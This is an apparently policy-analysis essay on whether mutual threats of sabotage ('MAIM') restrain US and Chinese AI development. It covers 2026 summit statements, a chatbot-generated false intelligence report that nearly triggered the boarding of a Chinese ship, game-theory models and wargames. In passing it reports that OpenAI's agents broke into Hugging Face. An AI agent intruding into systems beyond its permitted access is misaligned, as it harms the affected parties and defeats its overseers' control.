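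Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately, since leaders often say more in private than officials publish. But when only one side has reported an agreement, the other can easily disown it. His wording also leaves the agreement's scope unclear, because "any military decisions" covers far more than "major military actions". The difference matters to the Pentagon, which announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command in September. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

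Xi's phrase is more relevant to MAIM because, taken literally, a rule that AI must always remain under human control would forbid a fully autonomous intelligence recursion. China's account of the September summit contained the same principle, which is the closest either government has publicly come to endorsing the main red line in *Superintelligence Strategy*. But Xi presented it as a task for both countries and did not say what China would do if the United States ignored it. Bessent said the two presidents had agreed on human control, but he applied it only to military decisions.

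| Date | Measure | How it became public | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Statements by both governments | Nuclear command |
| September 2026 | Dialogue on risks and benefits | Statements by both governments | AI in general |
| September 2026 | Channel for AI incidents | Statements by both governments | Incidents that neither side has defined |
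| September 2026 | Memorandum on crisis communication | Announced as something to sign later | Military crises |
| November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's account | Major military operations, perhaps more |
| November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" | Trump's account | Unspecified |
| November 2026 | AI always under human control | China's account of Xi's remarks | All AI |

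### Confidence-building without limits

Lonergan, a specialist in cyber conflict, describes the September measures as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, so that an accident is less likely to turn into a conflict. The United States and the Soviet Union adopted many such measures during the Cold War. She argues that the September measures are not arms control, because they would not slow AI development in either country or change the balance between them, and they include no means of verification or enforcement.

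In her account, both governments want the military advantages of AI, including faster intelligence analysis and better targeting, but worry about machines influencing nuclear decisions. China warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could lead to miscalculation and damage strategic stability.

Defenders of MAIM could point out that MAD had confidence-building measures too. Berkowitz notes that some have compared the new channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, because each knew the other could destroy it and feared that a misunderstanding would start a nuclear war. A channel created because the two governments feared sabotage of their AI projects would be similar evidence for MAIM. But Bessent described risks from rogue agents and independent hackers, which threaten both countries from outside their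 rivalry. Those risks give the governments a reason to talk even if neither has considered attacking the other's laboratories.

The channel could still prevent a mistaken reprisal. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese laboratory, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Beijing might think Washington had ordered it. A quick denial from Washington could help, if Beijing believed it. The channel would be less useful against deliberate sabotage, because a government that had ordered a covert attack would also deny it.

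No public agreement between the two countries limits how capable an AI system may become, how much computing power a developer may use or how much research it may automate. Nor have they agreed on when sabotage would be a legitimate response, or on which data centres would be off limits in a crisis. India and Pakistan made a rule of that last kind in 1988, when they promised not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they exchange lists of those facilities every January. Mazarr would like the US and China to make a similar promise about AI data centres. If both kept it, the promise would undermine MAIM, which relies on the threat of such attacks.

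### The false report about a Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, days before Xi arrived in Washington, CNN reported that a chatbot's mistake had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring, during the war with Iran (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). An intelligence report had warned that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

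An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the material on board, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. The analyst then used AI again to put the result into the standard intelligence report format, and sent it out.

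By the time officials examined the report more closely, armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air. Four people described these preparations to CNN, and one source called the report "entirely false" and said it had almost started a war, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the analyst had used a commercial chatbot or a government one. The Pentagon did not comment. The story comes from anonymous sources, though several agree on the main events.

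Bessent's rule for military AI would not have prevented this near miss, because people were involved at every stage. Biddle (2026) emphasises in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the chatbot was under direct human supervision when it misled the military. An analyst asked the question and circulated the answer, and officers planned the operation. People stopped the operation only because someone decided to check. Requiring human involvement does little if the people involved trust anything in the right format.

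The incident channel might not have helped either. American officers did not know they were dealing with an AI incident until they found the mistake, and they were unlikely to warn Beijing that they were about to seize its ship. Better communication between the two militaries could have helped more, especially if the boarding had gone ahead and Chinese warships had responded.

The case shows how a maiming attack might begin by mistake. American forces already treated nuclear weapons components as something to intercept, so a plausible report was enough to start an operation. A clear red line makes a threat more believable, but it also makes it easier to act quickly on bad intelligence. If Washington adopted an equally firm red line for AI, a false report that a Chinese laboratory had begun a recursion could also start an operation, and officials would find that report much harder to check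 than a ship's cargo.

### Unofficial proposals

Scholars and former officials have more freedom to discuss such problems. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run an unofficial, or "Track Two", dialogue on AI and national security since 2019.

Contributors to Tsinghua CISS have proposed topics for the two governments to discuss. One considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two countries to identify "mutually acceptable red lines" instead. These would limit the use of AI in nuclear command, not AI's capabilities. Another would begin with misuse by non-state groups, where cooperation looks easiest, and suggests confidence-building measures to reduce cyber incidents involving AI. According to a third text from Tsinghua CISS, the two countries distrust each other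 so deeply that either could easily mistake such an incident for intentional escalation.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (IAPS), Godek and Elmgren propose a standing forum for AI incidents. They model it partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, a 1998 accord under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. They argue that Washington and Beijing can keep such talks going if meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides gain something practical. The short life of the Geneva channel suggests they are right to worry about whether talks will last.

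Neither government has announced adopting any of these proposals. The September channel resembles them, and Bessent shares the Tsinghua scholars' concern about non-state hackers, so officials may have borrowed some of the ideas. But the proposals are meant to prevent accidents and misuse. They don't include an agreement between Washington and Beijing on when one may disable the other's AI projects.

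### The problem of small steps

The two governments have no agreed red lines, and Wildeford and Delaney think deterrence needs them. A country can approach superintelligence gradually, through steps that each seem too small to fight over, which they call "salami slicing". They ask at which point China would draw the line.

An example with made-up numbers shows how this can defeat even a sensible government. Suppose a rival's finished project would do a country 100 units of harm, and the project advances in 50 steps that each contribute 2 units. An attack would end the project but cost the attacker 20 units, mostly in the risk of war. No single step justifies an attack, because 2 is less than 20. But an attack also prevents all the later steps. After *k* steps it is worthwhile if

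2 × (50 − *k*) > 20,

which holds until the project has taken 40 steps.

The country therefore has good reason to attack at any point before then. But it never has a good reason to attack today rather than after one more step, because it loses only 2 units by waiting and might learn that the danger was exaggerated. A cautious government could put off the decision 40 times, for a sensible reason each time, until it was too late. Drawing a red line in advance solves the problem by committing the government to act at a particular step.

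Automated research is advancing gradually. Between March and October 2026, the success rate of OpenAI's agents on two-to-four-hour tasks rose by an average of about three percentage points a month. A Chinese official following those figures would struggle to say which month should have prompted a warning.

Hendrycks and Khoja's escalation ladder is a good answer to small steps, because it gives a government options between war and doing nothing. If a mild act of sabotage has a downside of 1 unit and undoes one step, it is worthwhile every time. This would work only if the responses stayed small. A government that feared even minor sabotage could lead to war would have to count that risk as part of the downside, and might go back to waiting.

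Abecassis fears that a recursion would run its course too fast to serve as a red line. Hendrycks and Khoja think that, even in that case, inspections could support earlier red lines with wider safety margins. Earlier red lines would give governments more time to respond but a weaker case for acting. For example, a limit on the share of research that AI may do would leave years to respond, but few leaders would risk a war because a company had raised that share from 50% to 51%.

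### Whether a vague threat is enough

Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that red lines have to be precise. They argue that deterrence works by shaping how a rival perceives risk, which a deliberately vague threat can do. They point out that laws often use terms like "reasonable" and still constrain people, while tax law, which avoids such terms, is especially fragile. They have a point, because a precise limit also tells a rival how far it can safely go.

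The legal comparison leaves out the courts, though. People have a fair idea of what "reasonable" requires because judges have applied the word in thousands of cases, whereas nobody has ever enforced a limit on a rival's AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja propose that governments supply the missing detail by discussing how they would respond to specific developments. The two countries could use the new dialogue for this if both wanted to.

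Hendrycks and Khoja's main example of a vague threat is the American threat of a nuclear response to cyberattacks on infrastructure such as the power grid. The threat doesn't specify how much damage would trigger that response, but everyone knows what kind of act it covers and roughly what the punishment could be. A vague threat against an AI project would need to make both of those clear too. Hendrycks and Khoja accept a version of this when they agree that threatening sabotage over something as ill-defined as "AGI" would not work.

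Wildeford and Delaney use the same American policy to argue against MAIM. They cite the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear posture review, under which the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese cyberattack on an American data centre, or on the power plant that supplies it, might qualify. If vague threats deter, this one should discourage China from the sabotage that MAIM requires, so the best-known example of successful ambiguity protects AI projects at least as much as it endangers them.

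Critics and defenders of MAIM also disagree about whether anyone would accept such a threat as legitimate. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments regard training an AI model as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous, and that MAIM would need this to change. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms adapt to strategic realities, and that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. Norms could change again, but a deterrence regime that needs them to change does not exist yet.

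### Whether either government has issued a warning

No public statement by either government both names a kind of AI development and suggests that its rival would attack to stop it. Several statements come close to doing one of the two.

Xi has said he doesn't want AI outside human control, but he has not threatened anyone over it. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese models were dangerous and blamed them for AI-based cyberattacks. He concluded that the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Under MAIM, he might instead have warned China to stop building such models.

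Bessent's July warning about sanctions for copying American models is the closest thing to an ambiguous red line. He named an act and a likely punishment but left the exact threshold open. The questions Chinese developers then asked their regulator support Hendrycks and Khoja's view that imprecise threats can influence behaviour. However, Bessent's threat set no limit on how capable a Chinese system may become.

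Either government might have given the other a private warning. Trump's comments make this a little less likely. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. That would be a strange way to describe China's position if Beijing had recently threatened American AI projects. But Trump is an unreliable guide to Xi's views. He announced that Xi seemed to like the name "super intelligence", and Chinese officials then left the name out of their own account of the summit.

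## Do game-theory models and crisis simulations predict mutual sabotage?

Neither government has said publicly what it would do if the other began an intelligence recursion. Some researchers have tried to work this out by modeling each country's incentives as a mathematical game, and others by asking people to play the two governments in a simulated crisis. Both methods readily produce sabotage, but much less readily produce the restraint out of fear of sabotage that MAIM predicts.

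### A game in which sabotage always pays

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), published by RAND, models the race as a series of games between the United States and China. The first is a prisoner's dilemma that the countries play once. Each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage even though their economies would grow most if they cooperated.

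The numbers below are invented rather than taken from Root, but they give the same kind of game. Suppose each country gets a payoff of 10 from its AI if nobody interferes. Sabotage lowers the attacker's payoff by 1 and the victim's by 6. If only one country attacks, it also gains a lead worth 3, and the victim loses another 3 by falling behind. If both attack, neither gets a lead. The American payoff comes first in each cell.

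| | China leaves American AI alone | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **US leaves Chinese AI alone** | 10, 10 | 1, 12 |
| **US sabotages** | 12, 1 | 3, 3 |

If China leaves American AI alone, the United States gets a payoff of 12 by attacking and 10 by not attacking. If China attacks, the United States gets 3 by attacking back and 1 by not doing so. Attacking is better by 2 in either case, and China faces the same payoffs, so both countries attack and get 3 each, when they would get 10 each if neither attacked. Mutual attack is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither country can do better by changing only its own choice.

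The 6 points of damage don't affect either country's decision. A country suffers them if its rival attacks, but it can't influence whether that happens. Both countries move once, at the same time, so neither can make its attack conditional on what the other does. Each weighs only the 3 points at stake in the lead against the 1 point it loses by carrying out sabotage. Both would still attack if the damage were 60 points, so their vulnerability deters neither of them in this game.

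### Wonder weapons, repetition and shared danger

Root then adds repeated play, the chance to strike first, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring. Each makes the competition fiercer and less stable.

Wonder weapons raise the value of a lead. If a lead in the example is worth 30 points instead of 3, the advantage of attacking grows from 2 points to 29. The possibility of a preemptive strike puts pressure on each side to attack first. If the first attack also destroys the rival's means of attacking, the side that moves first gets 12 points and the other gets 1, so waiting to see what the rival does becomes dangerous.

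The finding on repetition is more surprising, because repetition usually makes cooperation easier. Suppose each country leaves the other's AI alone until the first attack and sabotages it in every round after that. An attacker then gets 12 once and 3 in each later round, instead of 10 every time. If *δ* is the chance that there will be another round, keeping the peace pays when

10 > 12 − 9*δ*,

which holds if *δ* is above about 22%. But with a lead worth 30, *δ* has to exceed 81%, and a wonder weapon might well end the contest, which makes another round less likely. Repetition can therefore fail to rescue cooperation when so much depends on a single breakthrough.

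Even where deterrence succeeds, each country refrains from sabotage because it fears sabotage in return, and both keep building AI as fast as they like. This isn't MAIM, because the threat of sabotage protects AI projects rather than restraining them.

Root eventually gets cooperation by adding dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse, proliferation and misalignment (AI that pursues goals nobody intended). These could give the two countries reason to cooperate on nonproliferation. In the example, suppose that any sabotage lowers both countries' payoffs by another 5 on average, perhaps because a country under attack cuts corners on safety. Attacking a peaceful rival now brings 7, which is less than the 10 from leaving it alone. Attacking a hostile rival brings −2, which is still better than the −4 from doing nothing. Peace and mutual sabotage are then both equilibria, and fear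 of a shared catastrophe makes peace possible.

The incentives could also change as AI improves surveillance, which *Against racing to AGI* suggests may make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible. Once a country would lose more by attempting sabotage than the lead is worth, neither country in the example attacks. But the threat of sabotage would no longer deter either country, so this calmer situation would not be an example of MAIM.

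### Racing without sabotage

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, leave sabotage out altogether. Their two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, which takes resources away from managing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. Four quantities determine what they do:

- *A* is the payoff to the country that gets AGI first.
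- *B* is the payoff to the other country, which adopts the technology later.
- *x* is the chance that a country at the baseline pace gets there first when its rival accelerates. It is less than one half.
- *c* is the cost of catastrophe or systemic harm, which both countries bear if either accelerates.

When both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country whose rival keeps to the baseline can therefore expect 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* if it does likewise, and (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* if it accelerates. Subtracting one from the other shows that accelerating pays when

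(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is the temptation to race, and the right side is the shared danger. If the temptation is larger, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If the danger is larger, it becomes a coordination game, in which each country wants to match the other. Holding back together is then stable, but so is racing, because once one country accelerates, both face *c* anyway, and holding back would only reduce the other's chance of winning.

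If *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.3, the temptation is 16. The table gives one country's expected payoff for a small danger and a large one.

| | *c* = 10 | *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 66 | 46 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 34 | 14 |

With *c* at 10, a country gains 6 by breaking ranks. With *c* at 30, it loses 14.

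Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation their assumption that both governments see the same benefits and risks. That assumption doesn't fit the public statements of 2026 very well. Xi warned about losing control of AI, while Trump called the danger a hoax, which amounts to setting *c* near zero. A government that sees so little danger will accelerate even if its rival is frightened enough to prefer a joint slowdown, and the rival, expecting this, should accelerate too.

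They also study a version in which the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Let *p* be the chance that it does not arrive in a given round. Until it does, each round brings ordinary returns: *C* to each country if both keep to the baseline, *D* to each if both accelerate, and *F* to one that accelerates alone. Each country threatens to accelerate for good if the other ever does. Holding back is then worthwhile when

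*c* + (*p* / (1 − *p*)) × (*C* − *D*) > (1 − *p*) × (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) + *p* × (*F* − *D*).

This example keeps the earlier numbers, with *c* at 10, and sets *C*, *D* and *F* to 4, 2 and 5. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, the left side is 28 and the right side is 4.3, so restraint holds comfortably. If the chance is 80%, the left side drops to 10.5 and the right side rises to 13.4, so both countries race. A threat that works for years can stop working as AGI gets close, because there may be no later round in which to carry it out.

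This is the closest Abraham and colleagues come to deterrence, and the punishment is racing. Threatening sabotage would have one advantage over threatening to race. Sabotage might delay AGI itself, so the punishment could still matter near the end.

### A game in which the threat works

Mutual sabotage and MAIM are different outcomes. In Root's one-shot equilibrium the countries attack each other, whereas under MAIM Hendrycks and colleagues expect the prospect of an attack to be enough to deter them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* groups both under a single "Threat of Sabotage" regime.

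To get their result, one country has to move after seeing what the other has done. Suppose the leading country decides whether to bid, and its rival then decides whether to sabotage the bid. These payoffs are again invented:

| Outcome | Leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| No bid | 10 | 10 |
| Bid, and no sabotage | 40 | −20 |
| Bid, and successful sabotage | 3 | 3 |

If the leader bids, the rival attacks, because its payoff is 3 if it attacks and −20 if it doesn't. The leader expects this and doesn't bid, because its own payoff is 3 if it bids and is attacked, and 10 if it doesn't bid.

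So MAIM is a coherent equilibrium, but only if the rival can stop bids reliably and is willing to try. If the rival stops a fraction *s* of bids, a bid brings the leader 40 − 37*s* on average, compared with 10 for not bidding. Bidding is therefore the worse choice only when *s* is above 81%. A rival that detects 90% of bids and stops 90% of those stops 81% overall, which is just short of the threshold. If the risk of nuclear war lowered the rival's payoff from sabotage from 3 to −30, the rival would let the bid go ahead, and a leader who knew this would bid.

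Some critics argue that MAIM has no stable equilibrium. They say a state would always gamble on building superintelligence because the reward might be unlimited, while sabotage, unlike nuclear retaliation, is uncertain and usually only delays a project.

The argument rules out deterrence entirely only if the reward is literally infinite, because then any chance of success, however small, outweighs any finite loss. That assumption is implausible, since a leader facing an infinite prize would have no reason to prefer a 99% chance of winning it to a 1% chance, and would accept near-certain nuclear retaliation for either. If the prize is very large but finite, a high enough success rate for sabotage will always deter. Raising the leader's payoff in the example from 40 to 400 raises the required rate from 81% to about 98%. That makes MAIM very fragile, which is still a serious problem for the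 theory.

Among RAND's models, *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, comes closest to producing restraint through threats. In its two-stage game, each state first chooses how much oversight to impose on its own AI industry, beyond what it would want for domestic reasons. The states then interact repeatedly until AGI arrives, and in each period each one complies with mutual restraint, races openly or cheats in secret.

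Some states would be deterred from cheating because they would suffer in any catastrophe they caused. But a state that cheats simply to get AGI first will stop only if it expects the other to catch and punish it. To make that possible, Sytsma and Moon recommend registers of computing power, licences, audits and incident reports, since a government that doesn't know what its own AI industry is doing can't prove to a rival that it is complying. If either state doubts that the other will be this transparent, both may stay opaque even though both would prefer restraint. The state with more to lose from transparency limits how open both will be.

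Sytsma and Moon also find that verification becomes less effective as AGI appears closer, for much the same reason that threats fail late in the game Abraham and colleagues describe. The only threats that still work may be about what happens after AGI arrives, such as, presumably, excluding a cheater from the benefits. Sytsma and Moon advise governments to prepare these threats in advance.

This is deterrence, but it is closer to arms control than to MAIM. The states in the game can't sabotage each other, and they need considerable transparency before threats have much effect. None of RAND's models shows how states could begin with rough threats and gain transparency later, as Hendrycks and Khoja hope.

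### Restraint without sabotage

Martin and Kelly (2026) are more optimistic. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published in the online law and policy journal Just Security two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, they argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In their second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited.

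By Abraham and colleagues' reasoning, the first claim holds only if the shared danger exceeds the temptation to race and each country expects the other to hold back, so a government that thinks its rival is accelerating should accelerate too, however dangerous that is. The case for restraint therefore depends heavily on the claim about auditing, but a developer that wanted to cheat would try to disguise automated research as ordinary work.

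*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also finds that self-interest can lead states to pause, depending on the gap in their capabilities, the winner's advantage, the severity of a catastrophe and the uncertainty about the technology. In one situation, "Safe Harmony", stopping is rational for both sides. In another, "Preemption", which here means racing first rather than attacking first, a race is the only stable outcome. Both states may admit that the race will probably end in ruin, but they fear the rival's first-mover advantage more.

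In these models, Washington and Beijing can both slow down without any threat of sabotage. If that happened, an observer would need to know each government's reasons before attributing the slowdown to MAIM.

### What players do

Simulations let people respond to each other in ways that a payoff table can't capture. In the MIRI essay, Abecassis describes two tabletop exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, in which the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both sides kept advancing, but more slowly. Abecassis had not come across a game in which unrestricted spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. He concedes that the sample is limited and doesn't give the number of games.

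This looks very much like Root's one-shot equilibrium, in which both sides attack, both lose some growth and neither gives up. It is some evidence for the vulnerability reading of MAIM and against the behaviour reading, because players who expected sabotage built anyway. But the game's designers or referees had to decide how much harm a cyberattack does. If they thought that sabotage causes delays, the players would have found that it does.

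Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) describes a game that produced more drastic behaviour. Four teams typically play governments, such as the United States and China, and other important actors in the race. The game's developers said that governments that believe they are falling behind sometimes use military force to keep the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI", and that this concern had been growing. Facilitators also observed that disrupting chip supplies slowed AI progress without stopping it, and made the situation less stable.

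In those games, the trailing side attacked the leader, which supports one part of MAIM that Burdette and Demelash doubt. But deterrence had already failed by the time anyone used force, because the leaders had evidently not held back enough to avoid an attack.

RAND designed a game called Breakwater to study attacks of this kind. According to RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), the game explores when competitors might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival, how their beliefs about the speed of AI development affect the risks they take, and what makes the contest more or less stable. A country might attack to secure its own lead or to keep the other from reaching AGI first. RAND describes its findings as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays. A new game is a reasonable source of hypotheses, but it can't show how often real governments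 would attack.

In another RAND exercise, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants' advice to the American government depended on how much time they thought it had. Those who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Leaders who came to share that belief might therefore check less than usual before acting, which is worrying under MAIM because a mistaken report could start an attack.

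The exercises in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* included physical attacks on AI infrastructure, but RAND wrote these into the scenario rather than leaving players to choose them. In the scenario, China exploits American discontent over AI and job losses before turning to violence. The players, who included former federal officials, acted as American policymakers in seven two-hour games between June 2025 and April 2026. They struggled to work out who was responsible for what, because protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attacks were hard to tell apart. If a state used mild sabotage as a warning, its victim might spend the crucial days arguing about who had done it.

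### Invented payoffs and small samples

A payoff table can show what follows from a set of assumptions. For example, if attacks can't depend on the rival's conduct, vulnerability alone deters nobody. How much Xi fears American dominance, and what risk of war Trump would accept to prevent a Chinese lead, have to be estimated separately. In the first table above, reducing the value of a lead from 3 to 0.5 is enough to make both countries leave each other alone, and nobody has measured the real value. No sabotage of a rival's training run is publicly known, which counts against a model that predicts mutual sabotage, though the attacks could be secret.

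Simulations have a similar weakness, because the designers decide what the players want. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* gives an example from a war game played by AI models. Two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, faced a crisis over a disputed border. They avoided war, and they avoided it again after the researchers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. The researchers then told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the countries used nuclear weapons. The researchers ran each version only a few times and say they can't be sure what caused the difference.

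AI models may not behave like ministers and generals, but human players' choices also depend on the instructions they get. One AI tabletop exercise had the Chinese side regard both human extinction and American AI dominance as unacceptable, which is roughly the premise of MAIM. If a Chinese team with those instructions sabotaged an American project, that would show what the premise implies but would not be evidence that Beijing holds it.

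A small number of games also leaves a wide margin of error. If seven independent games produced no attacks, the true rate among similar players could still be as high as 35%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If all seven produced one, the true rate could be as low as 65%. These margins account only for chance variation among similar players, and not for the difference between an American analyst playing Xi Jinping and Xi himself, who would face the consequences of starting a real war.

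## What else could explain why no open attack has happened?

If the United States and China were deterring each other from bidding for AI dominance, there would be no need for open attacks, but there might also be none without deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja's example of successful deterrence, the American power grid, has the same problem, because most countries without nuclear weapons haven't lost their grids to hackers either.

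The absence of an open attack is only weak evidence that MAIM is restraining the two countries. Suppose an analyst starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that it is. If MAIM is restraining them, a year without an open attack is 99% likely. If it isn't, such a year is still 97% likely, because nuclear powers rarely bomb each other. After one year without an attack, the analyst should raise the estimate to just 20.3%. The evidence would be strong only if the other explanations made an attack likely.

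At least five other explanations are available, and more than one may be true:

- *No bid yet.* Nobody has tried for dominance, so there has been nothing to punish. This predicts calm until a country nears an intelligence recursion, and then warnings or attacks.
- *Disbelief.* Leaders don't think a rival's AI could leave them defenceless. They should then treat AI as ordinary competition and make no threats, even as automated research advances.
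- *Fear of retaliation.* A government would like to stop its rival's project but dreads the response. Its hostility should show up in protests and hidden operations, while the rival builds as fast as it likes.
- *Secrecy.* Sabotage is already happening out of sight. Laboratories should suffer setbacks they can't explain, and some of the story should eventually leak.
- *Keeping up.* Each country expects to match the other's advances by stealing, copying and spending, so it should do a lot of all three.

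### How retaliation could protect AI projects

Under MAIM, a country holds back on AI because its projects are exposed to sabotage. If fear of retaliation stops its rivals from attacking, it can keep building even though its projects are exposed. Similarly, New York has little defence against Chinese nuclear missiles, but developers keep building towers there because the threat of American retaliation makes a launch so unlikely.

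Wildeford and Delaney apply this mainly to China, citing the 2018 US nuclear posture review's warning about cyberattacks. They expect a missile strike on a data centre to be more dangerous than a cyberattack, and think Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

Chinese projects have similar protection. An American strike on Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia would hit the territory of a nuclear power. Chinese hackers, who Washington says are hiding in American utilities' networks, could also retaliate by causing blackouts. China might respond less severely to milder sabotage, for example with new limits on rare earth exports.

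The protection is weaker if the victim can't tell who attacked it. Suppose an attack is worth *G* to the attacker. The victim identifies the attacker with probability *a*, then retaliates with probability *r* and does damage *R*. The attack pays on average when

*G* > *a* × *r* × *R*.

The threat of retaliation can prevent open attacks while leaving covert ones worthwhile. Suppose a victim retaliates half the time when it knows who attacked it, and does 100 units of damage. A missile strike that gains the attacker 30 units isn't worthwhile, because its source is obvious and the expected damage from retaliation is 50. A hack that gains 8 units is worthwhile if the victim has only a 10% chance of tracing it, because the expected damage is then 5.

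Wildeford and Delaney count the difficulty of tracing sabotage to its source as a weakness of MAIM, but that difficulty would also help a saboteur escape the retaliation they warn about. The saboteur would still need an operation quiet enough to avoid blame and damaging enough to stop a developer that keeps saved copies of its models.

Hendrycks and Khoja also dispute who the aggressor would be. Rehman and his RAND colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that those words apply to the pursuit of total dominance, and that a state is defending itself if it disrupts a rival's bid for dominance to preserve some balance of power.

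That could influence how other countries react. But the country that lost a data centre decides whether to retaliate, and it is unlikely to agree that it started the fight. Governments also find it easy to call an attack self-defence. When American bombers struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Trump told Congress that they had acted in "collective self-defense of our ally, Israel" (Congressional Research Service, 2025), but Iran still fired missiles at an American base.

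The self-defence argument is stronger as an account of motive, because leaders who expect a rival to crush them might attack despite the threat of retaliation. That threat protects AI projects best when rivals don't fear them much.

Washington could strengthen this protection by announcing that it would retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States commits to massive retaliation for any maiming attack, hardens its projects and hides how advanced they are. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. Until a government makes such a commitment, anyone who credits the threat of retaliation with keeping AI laboratories safe has the same difficulty as MAIM's defenders, because their evidence is that no attack has happened.

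### The attack on China that Washington called off

In older cases, declassified files let historians check what leaders were thinking. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used such files to reconstruct how the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. President Kennedy talked about sending an "anonymous airplane" to take out the Chinese facilities. His administration photographed them from spy planes and satellites, sought Soviet help and discussed possible action with Taiwan's government. In December 1963, shortly after Kennedy's death, the Joint Chiefs of Staff completed a plan for a conventional air attack. The plan required so many sorties that they also proposed studying a nuclear attack.

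Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, was much less alarmed. In 1963 he concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of military power in Asia, because China would remain far more vulnerable to the United States than the United States would be to China. One White House official inferred that Washington now had less reason to attack.

The following April, Robert Johnson examined the options for an attack in *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action* (1964). At best, an attack would put the Chinese facilities out of operation for four or five years, and Washington would then have to decide whether to attack again in worse conditions. Washington also couldn't be sure that it had found every site, and attacking China when it had not attacked anyone would be hard to justify.

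He was right to worry about the intelligence. His paper named two production sites, a plutonium reactor at Baotou and an unfinished uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou. According to Burr and Richelson, Baotou was a fuel plant, and China was building its reactor somewhere else. On 15 October 1964, CIA analysts expected a nuclear test within six to eight months. China tested a bomb the next day, using enriched uranium rather than the plutonium American analysts had assumed.

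By then, President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers had tentatively rejected an unprovoked strike by the United States alone. They made that decision at a White House meeting on 15 September but remained open to joint action with Moscow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*. Over lunch that day, Secretary of State Dean Rusk said the test was inevitable and that he knew of nothing he would do differently if he learned its date, according to CIA Director John McCone's *Memorandum of Discussion at Luncheon* (1964).

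Moscow didn't cooperate, and the president wanted to avoid a war with China, particularly before an election. His administration settled for monitoring the programme and restricting China's access to advanced technology, which resembles current American policy on Chinese AI.

The episode supports the possibility that planning, at least, is happening in secret. In 1988, Kennedy's former national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, dismissed the discussions as mere talk, but files declassified later revealed how much planning there had been. The lack of a published American or Chinese plan for attacking AI projects is therefore weak evidence that no such plan exists.

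But the episode is discouraging for MAIM, because China continued its nuclear programme even though the threat wasn't entirely secret. In 1963 the well-connected columnist Stewart Alsop wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that Kennedy's inner circle had agreed in principle to use whatever means necessary to stop China from getting the bomb.

### The attacks on Iran

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Israel and the United States bombed that programme in June 2025 and attacked Iran again in February 2026. Trump's stated aims for the second campaign included preventing an Iranian nuclear weapon and destroying Iran's missile industry, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran’s Missile and Nuclear Programs* (2026).

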